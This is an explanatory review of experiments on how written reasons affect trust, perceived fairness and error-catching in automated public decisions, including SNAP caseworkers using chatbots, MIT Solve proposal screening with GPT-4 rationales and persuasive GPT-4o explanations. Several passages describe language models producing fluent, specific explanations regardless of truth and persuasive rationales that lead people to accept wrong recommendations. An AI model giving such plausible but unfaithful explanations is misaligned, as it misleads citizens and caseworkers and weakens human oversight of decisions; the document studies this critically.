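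Participants rated the fairness of the decision and of the applicant's treatment, each from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. The table shows the gain in this average over a letter with no reasons, across all three cases.

| Reason in the letter | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| General rule | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| Rule and counterfactual | +0.74 | +1.10 |
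| Rule and cause | +0.82 | +1.22 |

Individual reasons raised fairness ratings more for automated decisions than for human ones. Without these reasons, participants rated human decisions more than 0.47 points fairer than automated ones. The gap fell to 0.21 points when the reason was a counterfactual and to 0.17 when it was a cause.

Henning and Langenbach go further and describe the gap as effectively closed in the university and refugee cases. That fits the university case, where the gap was 0.06 with the causal letter and 0.08 with the counterfactual one. In the refugee case it was still around 0.2, though the researchers could not rule out chance. In the daycare case a clear gap of 0.26 to 0.36 remained. Individual reasons also did no better than the placebo when a human official had decided on the university place. Henning and Langenbach suggest that the long admission rule in those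 letters may have overloaded readers, but the experiment can't show whether it did.

The researchers wrote all the letters themselves and kept the cases simple, with clear criteria that led directly to the outcome. They say it is an open question whether the results would hold for decisions that involve discretion. They did not tell participants that a decision was wrong, and participants had only the letter, so they had no way to find out. A real Ms L could phone the daycare centres and ask whether they had a place.

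If one of the centres did have a place and the software had missed it, the causal letter would have had the same wording and received the same fairness ratings. An agency could put the placebo sentence on any refusal, right or wrong, yet it produced about a quarter of the gain from the causal letter for automated decisions and nearly half for human decisions. At least that part of the gain cannot have come from people checking the decision.

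The larger gains came from reasons about the individual case, which language models can now produce easily. An official would normally have to look at Ms L's file to explain why she got no place. Given only the refusal, a language model can write an equally specific explanation, whether or not it is true. The experiment gives no reason to think that readers would rate a false explanation lower.

### Rating explanations beside the right answer

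Language models did write the explanations in *Selecting the Right LLM for eGov Explanations*, a study of tax refunds by Limonad, Fournier and colleagues (2025). The researchers wanted to help governments choose a model whose explanations citizens would trust, and they used four: Granite 3 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and Flan-UL2. All four are now old, so the ranking matters less than how the researchers produced it.

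The researchers invented three situations. In one, the tax authority has sent a return back because the income statements for March and June are missing. In another, an old debt of $100 has turned up, which the taxpayer may not have known about. In the third, an application seems to be stuck. Each model got a description of the refund process, including which steps cause which others, and wrote a reply to the taxpayer's question. The prompt for the missing statements limited the reply to 150 words and told the model to leave out any required actions. A taxpayer who has to correct and resubmit her return would probably want to know what those actions are, but the study was testing explanations rather than advice on what to do next.

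The 128 respondents each read two explanations by different models. They rated them from 1 to 7 on a questionnaire of 24 statements, such as that the explanation covered all aspects of the application's status. The fidelity score combined ratings for completeness, soundness and causability, and the interpretability score combined ratings for clarity, compactness and comprehensibility.

| Model | Rated fidelity | Rated interpretability |
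|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.05 | 4.44 |
| GPT-4o | 4.93 | 4.44 |
| Granite 3 8B | 4.81 | 4.54 |
| Flan-UL2 | 4.04 | 4.17 |

After the researchers adjusted for differences between raters, only the best and worst models differed clearly in fidelity, and the differences in interpretability were even weaker. A government choosing a supplier could use this survey to rule out Flan-UL2, but would have little basis for choosing among the other models.

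The respondents had one great advantage over real taxpayers. Beside each explanation they saw a "ground truth" version that the researchers had written for the same case, and their task was to judge the model's text against it. If a model had written that the statements for April and June were missing, a careful reader could have caught the mistake by comparing the two texts. No real taxpayer gets an answer sheet with her letter. (If she did, she would not need the letter.)

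Even so, the fidelity score measures opinion. Limonad and colleagues also asked respondents how much they trusted language models, and this was by far the strongest predictor of the scores. It accounted for about half of the variation in rated fidelity that the other factors left unexplained. Digital literacy and expertise in business processes made no significant difference. A single survey can't show which way the influence ran, since reading a good explanation might also raise someone's trust in language models. But two people could apparently give quite different scores to the same pair of texts, with the same number of errors, depending on how much they trusted language models.

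The researchers also had GPT-4o and Llama play the role of each respondent and rate the explanations against the same answer sheets. The models' fidelity ratings correlated with the human ones at only 0.25 and 0.22. Limonad and colleagues call this promising, but one would expect stronger agreement if people and models had both been reporting how closely one short text matched another.

Measuring fidelity would mean listing the facts of each case, such as the two missing months and the $100, and counting how many each explanation got right, much as Van den Bulck and colleagues compared narratives with recorded SHAP values. This would only show whether an explanation matched the researchers' account. The cases were invented, so no refund system had made a decision whose real causes could be compared with the explanation. None of the three decisions was wrong, either, so the study had no case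 in which a taxpayer needed the explanation to discover a mistake by the tax authority, such as overlooking a March statement she had sent or the $100 she had paid off years ago.

### What it is worth to feel fairly treated

One could reply that these researchers were not trying to measure error-finding, and that what they measured matters in itself. Henning and Langenbach give several reasons for caring about perceived fairness. People are more willing to comply with decisions and cooperate with authorities when they think the procedure is fair. An agency that expects public distrust may hold back from using an automated system even if the system is more accurate than its staff. And it is valuable, whatever the consequences, for a government to use procedures its citizens regard as fair. Limonad and colleagues add that distrust keeps people from using online government services.

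This reply is strong when the decision is right. In the police example, 9,000 of the 10,000 people had no crime to report, and a clear reason would save them the trouble of filing and waiting. Refusing someone without giving reasons is also a poor way to treat them, even when the refusal is correct, and agencies often have a legal duty to explain their decisions.

It is much weaker when the decision is wrong. Ana is eligible for the benefit, but her application failed because the software counted her lodger's wages. If a well-written letter leaves her feeling that the agency treated her fairly, she is less likely to appeal and so more likely to keep missing the monthly payments. A curt letter might have annoyed her enough to ask questions, but the agency's compliance figures would look better with the well-written one.

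Reasons could also improve decisions without any citizen catching an error. Nieuwenhuizen, who worked on the police experiments as a doctoral student, argues in a thesis defended in September 2025 that transparency has a disciplinary function. According to Utrecht University's summary, *Algorithmic transparency in government*, organisations that have to give insight into their algorithms often improve them. This would make decisions more accurate, which surveys of trust would not measure. But the effect presumably depends on bad decisions being hard to explain. An official who has to state why the lodger's wages count may notice that they don't. If a language model supplies a fluent reason for whatever the software decided, officials don't have to work out the reason themselves, and the pressure to fix the software may disappear.

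People can trust government more and still feel that citizens have less control. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, ran a survey experiment in the United Kingdom with short descriptions of tax administration, welfare benefits and bail decisions, handled either by people or with AI. When the description stressed how efficient the AI was, trust in government rose, but participants felt that citizens had less control. Trust and perceived control both fell sharply in all three policy areas when the description instead stressed that people cannot understand the AI's decisions, that the government can no longer do without AI, or that citizens cannot challenge the results.

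Wuttke and colleagues did not test explanations of individual decisions, and their participants again reacted to descriptions rather than to decisions they could check. Their results still suggest a limit to how much a reassuring letter can help an agency. People who trust a system because its letters are pleasant and specific may stop trusting it if they later learn that they have no way to challenge it. Reasons that help someone win an appeal would address this problem directly.

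In *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten people who had applied for SNAP and been rejected at least once. Each read a simulated rejection letter and pointed out anything confusing. They could then ask an assistant questions about the letter or their own experience. The researchers had built the assistant from GPT-4o and an official policy manual. A policy manager and the head of a non-profit organisation had tried it beforehand, and advised that it should explain the rules at the reading level of a ten- or eleven-year-old without dropping any necessary detail.

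Much of the appeal was being able to ask questions without embarrassment. Hostile or suspicious caseworkers had made some applicants feel like criminals, and even neutral ones could leave them feeling guilty about needing help. With a machine, participants expected to feel less watched and freer to say what they liked. This is a real benefit that a letter alone cannot provide. It might also help applicants find errors, since someone who is comfortable asking why the agency counted her lodger's wages is more likely to learn that it should not have. That depends on the assistant giving the right answer, and ten interviews about a made-up letter cannot show how often it would.

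Participants saw the assistant as competent, honest or well-meaning, which seemed to make applying less of a burden, but Jo and colleagues think some of this trust may have been excessive. People often preferred a caseworker or an AI system without clear evidence about either, so the researchers want agencies to publish performance figures that applicants can use to choose. An applicant who knew how often the assistant was wrong could decide how far to rely on it, but she would still have to check the answer about her own case.

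## Caseworkers in Los Angeles answering food-assistance questions with a chatbot

Applicants who are unsure of the rules often ask a caseworker at a non-profit organisation, who advises them on their application but has no part in the agency's decision. Caseworkers may have to know a dozen or more programmes, so few are experts in any one. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot's suggestions help caseworkers answer questions about CalFresh correctly.

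Bad advice at this stage is hard to undo. A client whose caseworker tells her she doesn't qualify may never apply, and then she has no refusal to appeal. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 44% for the share of SNAP denials that are wrong, so a caseworker who knows the rules may be the first person to notice a mistake. Gosciak and colleagues studied caseworkers rather than clients partly because a trained professional can stop a chatbot's wrong answer before it reaches the client. They could test this directly because they controlled which suggestions were wrong.

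### What the caseworkers saw

The researchers started from federal quality-control records of mistakes that agency staff make in SNAP cases, such as misapplied deductions. GPT-4 drafted questions about these mistakes. Experts who had worked as SNAP auditors in two states revised the drafts, and at least two of them confirmed each answer. This produced 770 multiple-choice questions with four or five options each. A card beside each question lists the client's age, gender, citizenship, disability status and employment. In one question, the client wants to deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, which an older client on Social Security can do but a younger client without a disability cannot.

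Between May and July 2025, 125 caseworkers each answered 45 of the questions. A control group of 31 saw only the question and the card. The other 94 also saw a suggestion with every question, and the researchers set the share of correct suggestions at one of ten levels, from 53% (21 wrong out of 45) to 100%.

The suggestions came from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The researchers told the models to choose an option, give a rationale that did not mention the option's letter, and then give the letter. Caseworkers saw the rationale without the letter, and it appeared gradually, as if a chatbot were typing. It did not quote the policy manual. Some of the generated rationales only repeated the question and the answer, while others added information. For each question, SNAP experts and the researchers picked the most helpful right suggestion and, where the models had made a usable mistake, the most plausible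 wrong one. Of the study's 89 different questions, 35 had a wrong suggestion that at least some caseworkers saw.

### Right and wrong suggestions

| Suggestions | Caseworkers | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 49% |
| Low quality (53–73% right) | 26 | 57% |
| Medium quality (80–93% right) | 17 | 73% |
| High quality (96–100% right) | 51 | 76% |

Random guessing would have scored 20% to 25%. The questions were deliberately hard, and caseworkers said that only about half resembled situations they met in their daily work, so a score of 49% does not mean that caseworkers give wrong advice half the time.

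Even the worst chatbot raised the average score, but wrong suggestions can still do harm that an average doesn't show. To isolate that harm, Gosciak and colleagues compared answers to the 35 questions that came with a wrong suggestion at least once.

| Questions | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% |
| 4 easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| 11 medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
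| 20 hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |

Correct chatbot suggestions reduced caseworkers' wrong answers by a little over half, from 62% to 27%. Incorrect suggestions reduced their right answers by about half, from 38% to 19%. So incorrect suggestions swayed caseworkers almost as easily as correct ones did.

Wrong suggestions did the most harm on easy questions. Caseworkers answered three out of four of these correctly unaided, but fewer than one in three with a wrong suggestion. Part of this drop may come from how the researchers defined "easy". They sorted questions by the control group's accuracy, so a few lucky guesses could make a question count as easy. Lucky guesses can't explain a fall of 45 percentage points, though. Every participant also answered the same three questions, regardless of the control group's results. Accuracy on these was 58% unaided, 82% with a right suggestion and 25% with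 a wrong one.

Questions whose answer depended on the client's circumstances were harder. Caseworkers got 33% of these right unaided and 7% when shown a wrong suggestion, though the figures are rough because there were only four such questions. Ana lost her benefit because of this kind of mistake. The rule about medical travel is real, and a suggestion can sound just as authoritative when it applies the rule to the wrong client.

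### Relying too much and too little

Caseworkers who saw high-quality chatbot suggestions scored 76%, but they could have scored about 98% by following every suggestion. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau", meaning that people perform below the quality of the help they get. Caseworkers' accuracy began to lag behind the chatbot's when the chatbot was about 80% accurate, and the gap was widest on hard questions. Even when every suggestion was right, caseworkers answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly.

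The word "plateau" suggests that better chatbots eventually stop helping, and the evidence for that is weaker. Across all the questions, caseworkers were right about 79% of the time with a right suggestion and 18.5% of the time with a wrong one. If those two rates are the same for good and bad chatbots, caseworkers' accuracy should follow a straight line:

accuracy = 18.5% + 0.6 × (share of suggestions that are right)

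This predicts scores of about 56%, 71% and 77% for the three groups, and the actual scores were 57%, 73% and 76%. On this reading, a better chatbot always helps, but each extra 10 points of chatbot accuracy adds only about 6 points to the caseworkers' accuracy, so the gap between the two widens steadily. Only five to eight caseworkers were tested at each level of chatbot accuracy below 96%, too few to tell a straight line from one that flattens.

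The same group can rely on a chatbot too much and too little at once. Suppose caseworkers answer 100 questions like the 35 above, with a chatbot that gets about 80 of them right. They accept about 58 of the right suggestions and reject the other 22, which is under-reliance. On the 20 questions with wrong suggestions, they get about four right instead of the roughly eight they would have got right alone, which is over-reliance. They get 62 right in total, compared with 38 unaided and 80 if they had accepted every suggestion. If they could accept every right suggestion and ignore every wrong one, they would get about 88 right.

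Telling these caseworkers to trust the chatbot more would therefore raise their score. Gosciak and colleagues consider correct suggestions that caseworkers don't use the much larger problem as chatbots improve, and they are right in terms of the number of answers. But a caseworker who accepts every suggestion cannot stop a wrong answer from reaching a client, which was one of the reasons for having a caseworker.

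Caseworkers seem to have been very poor at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. On the 35 questions, they accepted 73% of the right suggestions and may have accepted up to 81% of the wrong ones, though some of their wrong answers could have been options that the chatbot had not suggested. They also agreed with good and bad chatbots about equally often. The number of suggestions a caseworker had already accepted was the best predictor of whether she would accept the next one, which looks more like habit than judgement about each answer.

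Caseworkers also could not tell how accurate their chatbot was overall. The correlation between perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation probably understates their ability slightly, because more than half of those with a chatbot had one that was at least 96% accurate, which left most of them little variation to detect, and the design as described gave them no feedback on their answers. Still, caseworkers whose chatbot was wrong on nearly half the questions should have had some reason to suspect it. About three-quarters of those who saw suggestions called the chatbot very or extremely helpful.

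Caseworkers who thought more highly of their chatbot scored better. One would expect this even if they could not tell which suggestions were right, because the worst chatbot was right 53% of the time and caseworkers without one only 49%. Following every suggestion was therefore a good strategy in this experiment, though it would be a bad one for a caseworker who knew the programme well.

### What the experiment can show about explanations

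Gosciak and colleagues varied whether a suggestion was right, but every suggestion was a rationale. The experiment shows that trained people who read a model's reasons still missed most of its mistakes, but not whether they would have missed more or fewer with a bare answer. The reasons may have helped a few caseworkers notice a bad argument, and they may have led others to abandon something they knew. Separating these effects would require a group that saw the same right and wrong answers without any rationale.

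The wrong suggestions were also more plausible than typical mistakes, because experts had selected them for plausibility. But the models had at least made these mistakes while trying to answer correctly, unlike the mistakes in Fan and colleagues' exam-question experiment.

Inattention doesn't seem to explain the results. Halfway through, the researchers inserted a question that told participants to choose an answer they would not otherwise pick, and 37% failed to do so. The 79 who passed had almost the same results as the whole group. They scored 50% unaided and 77% with the best chatbots, and on the 35 questions a wrong suggestion reduced their accuracy from 39% to 21%. Gosciak and colleagues kept everyone in the main analysis because they thought distraction was realistic for caseworkers with many demands on their time.

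The request not to use outside tools is a more serious limitation. Normally, 63% of the participants search Google at least once a day, and 37% consult a policy manual at least once a week. In the experiment they had only their memory and the text on the screen, and they typically spent less than 40 seconds on a question, with or without a suggestion. So the experiment measured whether they could recognise a wrong answer by reading it. With a manual, the control group would probably have scored higher, and some caseworkers would have caught more of the chatbot's mistakes. But caseworkers may not look up an answer if a plausible rationale has removed their doubts.

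The multiple-choice format also made the task unlike a conversation with a client. A caseworker could compare the suggestion with three or four alternatives, one of which was always right. In practice she gets a single answer and has to think of the alternatives herself. Chatbots also do worse on open questions. The researchers tested a real chatbot that the company Nava built for Los Angeles caseworkers, and it answered 85% of the study's multiple-choice questions correctly but only 76% of the same questions in open form.

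Newer models still make wrong suggestions often enough that it matters whether caseworkers catch them. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tests models on 459 SNAP scenarios, with scoring rules that policy experts have checked. On 12 October 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 76.93%, even though it could search the web and ask follow-up questions. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but neither suggests that caseworkers will soon have a chatbot as accurate as the ones most of the experiment's participants saw.

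### Giving caseworkers something to check

Gosciak and colleagues suggest telling caseworkers how accurate the chatbot is overall, which could reduce under-reliance. They also consider warnings and confidence scores, but warnings might make people distrust correct suggestions too, and confidence scores may not improve accuracy when people and models make similar mistakes. They think caseworkers perhaps should not use a chatbot at all for the most consequential questions, such as whether a client is eligible.

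Gosciak and colleagues' most promising proposal is to quote the policy word for word, so that a caseworker can find the rule and confirm the answer. They point out that this takes time and motivation, which the failed attention checks suggest caseworkers may lack. Earlier research found that citations can raise people's reported trust, and Gosciak and colleagues are now studying whether they also make caseworkers more accurate, but results are not yet available. A quotation would help most when the chatbot has the rule itself wrong, and less in a case like Ana's unless it included the lodger rule.

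Nava PBC's *Assistive Chatbot* page describes a chatbot that gives a generated answer followed by direct quotations from its sources. The people who help clients with benefits had told Nava that they wanted to know where the information came from. This was difficult to provide because one early design gave more accurate answers with less helpful quotations, and another did the reverse. The company says a third design combined the strengths of both.

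Caseworkers who want to see a source may not read it, however. One user praised the tool because "I don't have to go outside of the chatbot" to search for answers. If that is the main attraction, many caseworkers may treat the quoted source as a sign that someone could check the answer, without checking it themselves.

*Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, reports a 14-week pilot of the real chatbot, which gives citations, with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. About 65% of those with access used the chatbot, sending an average of 14 prompts each, or roughly one a week, and use declined over time. Its answers required a tenth- to twelfth-grade reading level, above the recommended eighth. The pilot's key findings cover usage, satisfaction, workload and readability, but not how often caseworkers opened a cited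 source or caught a mistake. The paper also estimates that the chatbot improves accuracy by 40% on average, but that figure appears to come from the randomised experiment, where the suggestions had no citations, so it provides little evidence about whether citations help.

Satisfaction is also a poor substitute for counting errors when the users are officials who decide cases. Magesh and colleagues built a system for staff who rule on unemployment claims in Colorado. It identifies points that need clarifying, such as a disagreement between a worker and an employer, and drafts questions that the official can edit before sending. Officials rated it highly, and its questions were better than those in past cases. But in a randomised trial on real historical claims, officials who used it did no better on quality or speed than officials who worked without it under the same conditions. Drafting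 questions does have one advantage over suggesting answers, since an official can delete a pointless question without knowing how the case should be decided.

How easily a caseworker can check a model's help may depend on the task. She can quickly check a date that the model has copied from a document, but to check its view of whether an excuse is reasonable, she has to form her own. Drobotowicz, Ylipulli and colleagues (2026), in *Automate, Assist, Avoid*, studied caseworkers at a Finnish public institution who make decisions on citizens' cases. They broke the decision process into smaller tasks and explored with the caseworkers which ones a language model could usefully help with. They argue that the process varies considerably between settings, so a tool that suits one office may not suit another.

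Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, found a similar divide in child welfare. They worked with a large Canadian agency that worried it was staying involved with some families for too long. Its caseworkers agree on a plan with each family, with goals such as a parent learning to control his anger, and record their visits and calls in long case notes. The researchers used a language model, running on local computers to protect the families' privacy, to find notes relevant to these goals. The model could help signal progress or a departure from the plan, but it failed to detect developments that take a social worker's training and discretion to recognise, which is where staff would most want help.

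A caseworker can check a flagged note by reading it, but she can discover a warning sign the model missed only by reading all the other notes or by already knowing the family. Moon and colleagues review earlier studies in which child-welfare workers overrode mistaken recommendations from predictive software. Those workers had often met the people concerned, whereas the caseworkers in the Los Angeles experiment had only a card with five facts about an imaginary client.

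## Recommendations with and without written reasons: two experiments

The Los Angeles experiment had no group that saw the chatbot's suggestions without reasons, so it could not isolate the effect of the reasons. Two other experiments with language models included such a group. In one, people screened real funding applications, and in the other they guessed facts about strangers.

### Screening health proposals

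MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, finds and funds start-ups that work on social problems. Its staff normally reject about half of the applications in a first screening. They check whether the application is complete and intelligible, whether the product has reached at least the prototype stage, whether it addresses the challenge, whether it relies on technology, and whether it is good enough to send to an outside reviewer. Failing any one criterion is enough for rejection. The staff regard the first and last criteria as subjective and the other three as factual.

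For *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2024), Lane, Boussioux and colleagues picked 48 health proposals at random from 531 and had GPT-4 judge each one. The model wrote about 200 words on every criterion and estimated the chance that the proposal met it. An estimate below 75% counted as a fail. The researchers call this cut-off somewhat arbitrary, and they chose it because MIT Solve wanted to screen out more than half of the applications. GPT-4 recommended 20 of the 48. One of the researchers said in ESSEC Knowledge's podcast *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox* that the text is "not really AI explaining itself" but a rationale for the verdict. The experiment therefore tests plausible explanations, and nobody checked whether they were faithful.

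The 228 screeners were 20 members of MIT Solve's staff, 52 of its reviewers and affiliates, 113 business undergraduates, and 43 students or recent graduates from a leadership programme. Each worked under two of three conditions: without recommendations, with GPT-4's verdicts alone, and with the verdicts and the reasons for them. They could always read the full application, and they had two and a half minutes for each one.

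| | No AI | Verdict only | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with GPT-4 overall | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Agreed when GPT-4 passed a proposal | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Agreed when GPT-4 rejected a proposal | 38% | 60% | 65% |
| Proposals passed | 68% | 62% | 57% |

The verdicts alone raised agreement with GPT-4 by 19 percentage points. Adding the reasons raised it by only two more, and that further increase came entirely from proposals that GPT-4 had rejected.

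But the reasons made a large difference when GPT-4 rejected a proposal on subjective grounds. Unaided screeners passed 76% of these proposals. The verdict alone lowered that rate by 20 points, and the verdict with reasons lowered it by 32. When GPT-4 rejected a proposal on factual grounds, the reasons made no clear difference, with the pass rate falling by 23 points without them and 20 points with them. MIT Solve's own people responded to the rejections much as the students did.

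So the reasons were most persuasive where screeners had the least to check. A screener who reads that a product has no prototype can look for one in the application. But if she reads that the proposal isn't good enough to deserve a reviewer's time, she can only weigh a confidently written 200-word explanation against her own impression.

Lane and colleagues also recorded mouse clicks for most of the screeners. When GPT-4 rejected a proposal on factual grounds and gave its reasons, the screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule it. The reasons may have given them something to check, or screeners who already disagreed may have gone looking for support. The clicks don't show whether they were right to overrule.

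The time limit probably made checking harder. Reading five rationales of 200 words each takes about four minutes at an ordinary pace, which is longer than screeners had for the whole decision. They took equally long in all three conditions, so any time they spent on GPT-4's reasons presumably left less time for the proposal. An official with a whole morning for a difficult case might behave differently.

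### One experiment, three conclusions

The 2024 analysis mostly measured how often screeners passed a proposal and how often they agreed with GPT-4, neither of which shows whether they decided well. Even so, *The Future of Decision-Making*, a summary for executives from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, called the recommendations with reasons "particularly effective" and noted that screeners followed them more often. It also described the screeners who had AI as more discerning. They were stricter, but a screener can become stricter by rejecting more proposals of every quality, without getting better at telling good ones from bad.

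Lane and colleagues were more careful. They put a question mark after their title, and their discussion mentioned a supplementary comparison with quality ratings by external judges. By those ratings, the screeners who saw verdicts without reasons had selected better proposals than either the unaided screeners or those who saw reasons.

By 2025 this comparison had moved into the abstract of the conference paper *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, which reported on 3,002 screening decisions. Both groups with AI did better than the unaided screeners. Those given written reasons followed the AI's recommendations more often than those given recommendations alone, but their decisions were no better. There were also signs that the reasons led screeners to reject unconventional proposals with high potential.

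The 2025 analysis found that screeners agreed more with GPT-4 when its reasons were persuasive and consistent across the criteria. That consistency is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be, because the same model wrote all five rationales about the same application and could easily carry a misreading from one criterion to the next.

The 2026 version is less favourable to the reasons. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes its finding that bare recommendations "improve decision quality, whereas narrative explanations do not". For this version, the researchers compared each decision with the judgment of an expert panel. Screeners who saw reasons rejected substantially more proposals that the panel wanted to advance. They also spotted and rejected fewer wrong recommendations, which the researchers call productive overrides. But according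 to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an account of the same research by the technology company Okoone, screeners who saw reasons also advanced fewer proposals that the panel would have rejected.

All three versions describe an experiment with 228 people and 48 proposals, so the big change was in what the researchers counted as success. In every version, reasons increased compliance, but the finding about quality changed. In 2025, screeners with reasons still did better than screeners with no AI, while in 2026 reasons cancelled the improvement that came from verdicts alone. The compliance finding therefore deserves more weight than the quality finding.

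(Both Wright and Okoone call the 228 screeners experienced evaluators, which is generous to the 113 undergraduates.)

### Four experts as an answer key

According to Okoone, the panel consisted of four human experts. That is a small number for judgments of this kind. Competent people can disagree about whether a health start-up deserves a second look, and a panel of four can split evenly. If three experts would advance a proposal and one would not, a screener who rejects it has made an error by the panel's standard, even though one of the four experts agrees with her.

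The number of proposals is a bigger limit than the number of experts. The more than 3,000 decisions were scored against the panel's verdicts on only 48 proposals, and a different panel that reversed three of those verdicts would change 6% of the answer key. There is even less evidence on wrongly rejected proposals, because GPT-4 recommended rejecting only 28, and only those the panel liked could count as mistakes.

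The cut-off matters too. If the researchers had set it at 60%, GPT-4 would probably have rejected fewer proposals and written reasons for fewer bad rejections. A system that was too lenient might instead have written persuasive reasons for advancing weak proposals.

Still, the researchers used the same panel for every condition and assigned the conditions at random, so random mistakes in the answer key would tend to blur differences between the groups rather than create them. Such mistakes would also make any improvement from the reasons harder to detect, so the null result is weaker evidence than the rise in wrongful rejections. The rise is also to be expected, because if reasons make people follow more rejections, and some of those rejections are wrong, people will wrongly reject more proposals.

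Nobody, including the panel, knows which of the 48 start-ups would have improved anyone's health. That matters less for a first screening, which is meant to pick out what experts would want to read. An experiment on benefit eligibility would have more definite correct answers to compare decisions against.

According to Okoone, the researchers suggest that written reasons could suit fraud detection and compliance screening, where an organisation may want its staff to be more cautious. But a more cautious fraud unit treats more people as suspects. Michigan had already harmed people by acting on bad fraud flags from its old unemployment system, and persuasive written reasons would have made those flags harder to question. The researchers also propose testing systems that give reasons on both sides.

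### Guessing incomes and grades

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) used old records with known outcomes, which gave them an answer key. Half of their 320 online participants saw details such as a person's age, education and marital status, and judged whether that person earned more than the inflation-adjusted equivalent of $50,000 in 1994. The other half judged whether a secondary-school student had passed a course, from facts such as study time, absences and the parents' education.

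All participants saw a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right about 72% to 76% of the time on income and 67% to 69% on the students. A quarter saw only the prediction. The rest also saw an explanation, which the researchers told GPT-4o to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive way. The persuasive prompt asked for the decision first and then the explanation, so the explanation can't have shaped the decision.

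Each participant judged 20 people. The explanation appeared word by word, and participants could answer only once it was complete. After each answer, they rated their confidence and learned whether they had been right. This feedback gave them a chance to notice GPT-4o's mistakes and find out how reliable it was.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the bare prediction and the three kinds of explanation (p = 0.44, meaning that chance alone would produce differences at least this large 44% of the time). Before collecting the data, the researchers had registered the hypothesis that accuracy would fall as the explanations became more persuasive. With about 80 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a difference of two or three percentage points. The explanations also didn't noticeably change how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

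Reliance changed (p = 0.03), but again not as predicted. Marusich and colleagues had expected people to follow GPT-4o more often as its language became more persuasive. Instead, neutral explanations increased reliance most clearly. Mildly persuasive ones had a similar but less certain effect, and reliance tapered off with the extreme ones, perhaps because their exaggerated and manipulative language put people off. An agency that banned persuasive language from its chatbot would therefore not prevent the increase in reliance, because neutral explanations also produced it.

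Reliance rose but accuracy didn't, even though GPT-4o was usually right. The researchers looked into why after seeing their main results. Participants who saw only the prediction were fairly discerning, following correct predictions more often than wrong ones. With explanations, participants followed both correct and wrong predictions more often, and the increase was at least as large for the wrong ones.

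A made-up example shows how these effects can cancel. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and explanations raise people's acceptance of its correct predictions by 4 percentage points and of its wrong ones by 8. People gain 2.8 points of overall accuracy from the correct predictions and lose 2.4 from the wrong ones. Their accuracy barely changes, but they become noticeably worse at catching mistakes. Researchers who reported only accuracy would conclude that the explanations had no effect.

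The evidence for the drop in discernment is weaker than the evidence for the rise in reliance, because the researchers looked for the drop only after they had the data. Two other findings have the same weakness. People took longest to decide after reading an extremely persuasive explanation, even though the timer started only when the whole text was on the screen. Also, 30% of participants who saw only a prediction and 31% of those who saw neutral explanations were more accurate than GPT-4o, compared with 23% and 24% in the two persuasive groups. These differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

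GPT-4o is now an old model, but Marusich and colleagues ran the same prompts on newer ones, compared the texts and the accuracy of the predictions, and don't expect the results to change much. A more important limit is that neither task allowed verification in Fok and Weld's sense. A paragraph about a student's absences can't show that he failed, and an explanation can't prove a judgment on MIT Solve's subjective criteria. Both experiments therefore tested written reasons where, according to the theory, they should help least. An explanation that points to a payslip and a rule might do better.

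### Gains that come from deference

Other experiments have found that explanations make people more accurate. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnoses with AI advice and paid them based on their performance. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was correct and lowered it by 4.6 points when the advice was wrong.

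Whether explanations help on average then depends almost entirely on how often the system is right. If its advice is right 80% of the time, the students gain about 2.5 points overall (80% of 4.3 minus 20% of 4.6). If it is right about half the time, they gain nothing. This gain comes from deferring to the system, which doesn't help a patient whose case the system got wrong. Even a large gain in overall accuracy can't show that people became better at telling good advice from bad, especially when the system is usually right.

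Some of the more encouraging evidence comes from people who can compare the AI system's advice with something they see. Zewe (2026), in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that people without medical training deferred to AI assistance on skin cancer even when it was wrong, but clinicians were more likely to catch the errors. A dermatologist can compare the advice with the mole itself. Marusich and colleagues also mention an experiment by Leichtmann and colleagues (2024) in which explanations improved people's decisions about picking mushrooms. Participants could presumably check those explanations against what they saw.

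Expertise alone does not seem to be enough. MIT Solve's experts were about as susceptible to written reasons as the students were, and the trained caseworkers in Los Angeles missed most of the chatbot's mistakes. Having both the knowledge and the evidence to apply it to may have helped the clinicians.

Explanations might also help people judge how confident to be. Digital Health Insights reports a study in which explanations from a language model did not make physicians significantly more accurate than the AI prediction alone did, but brought their confidence closer to their actual accuracy. That could help in an office where an unsure caseworker can check the manual or ask a colleague. Marusich and colleagues found no such benefit for the general public.

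A model's confidence estimate may sometimes help people catch its mistakes better than a written explanation does. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Cohen, Kraus and colleagues in which people caught 16.2% of a model's mistakes when it had explained its answer, and 37.5% when they saw only its estimate of how likely the answer was to be right. The difference across the four kinds of support that the researchers compared fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055), so these figures are weaker evidence against explanations than they appear. In August 2026 the researchers revised their paper, dropped "Persuasion Paradox" from its title, and concluded that no single kind of support works everywhere.

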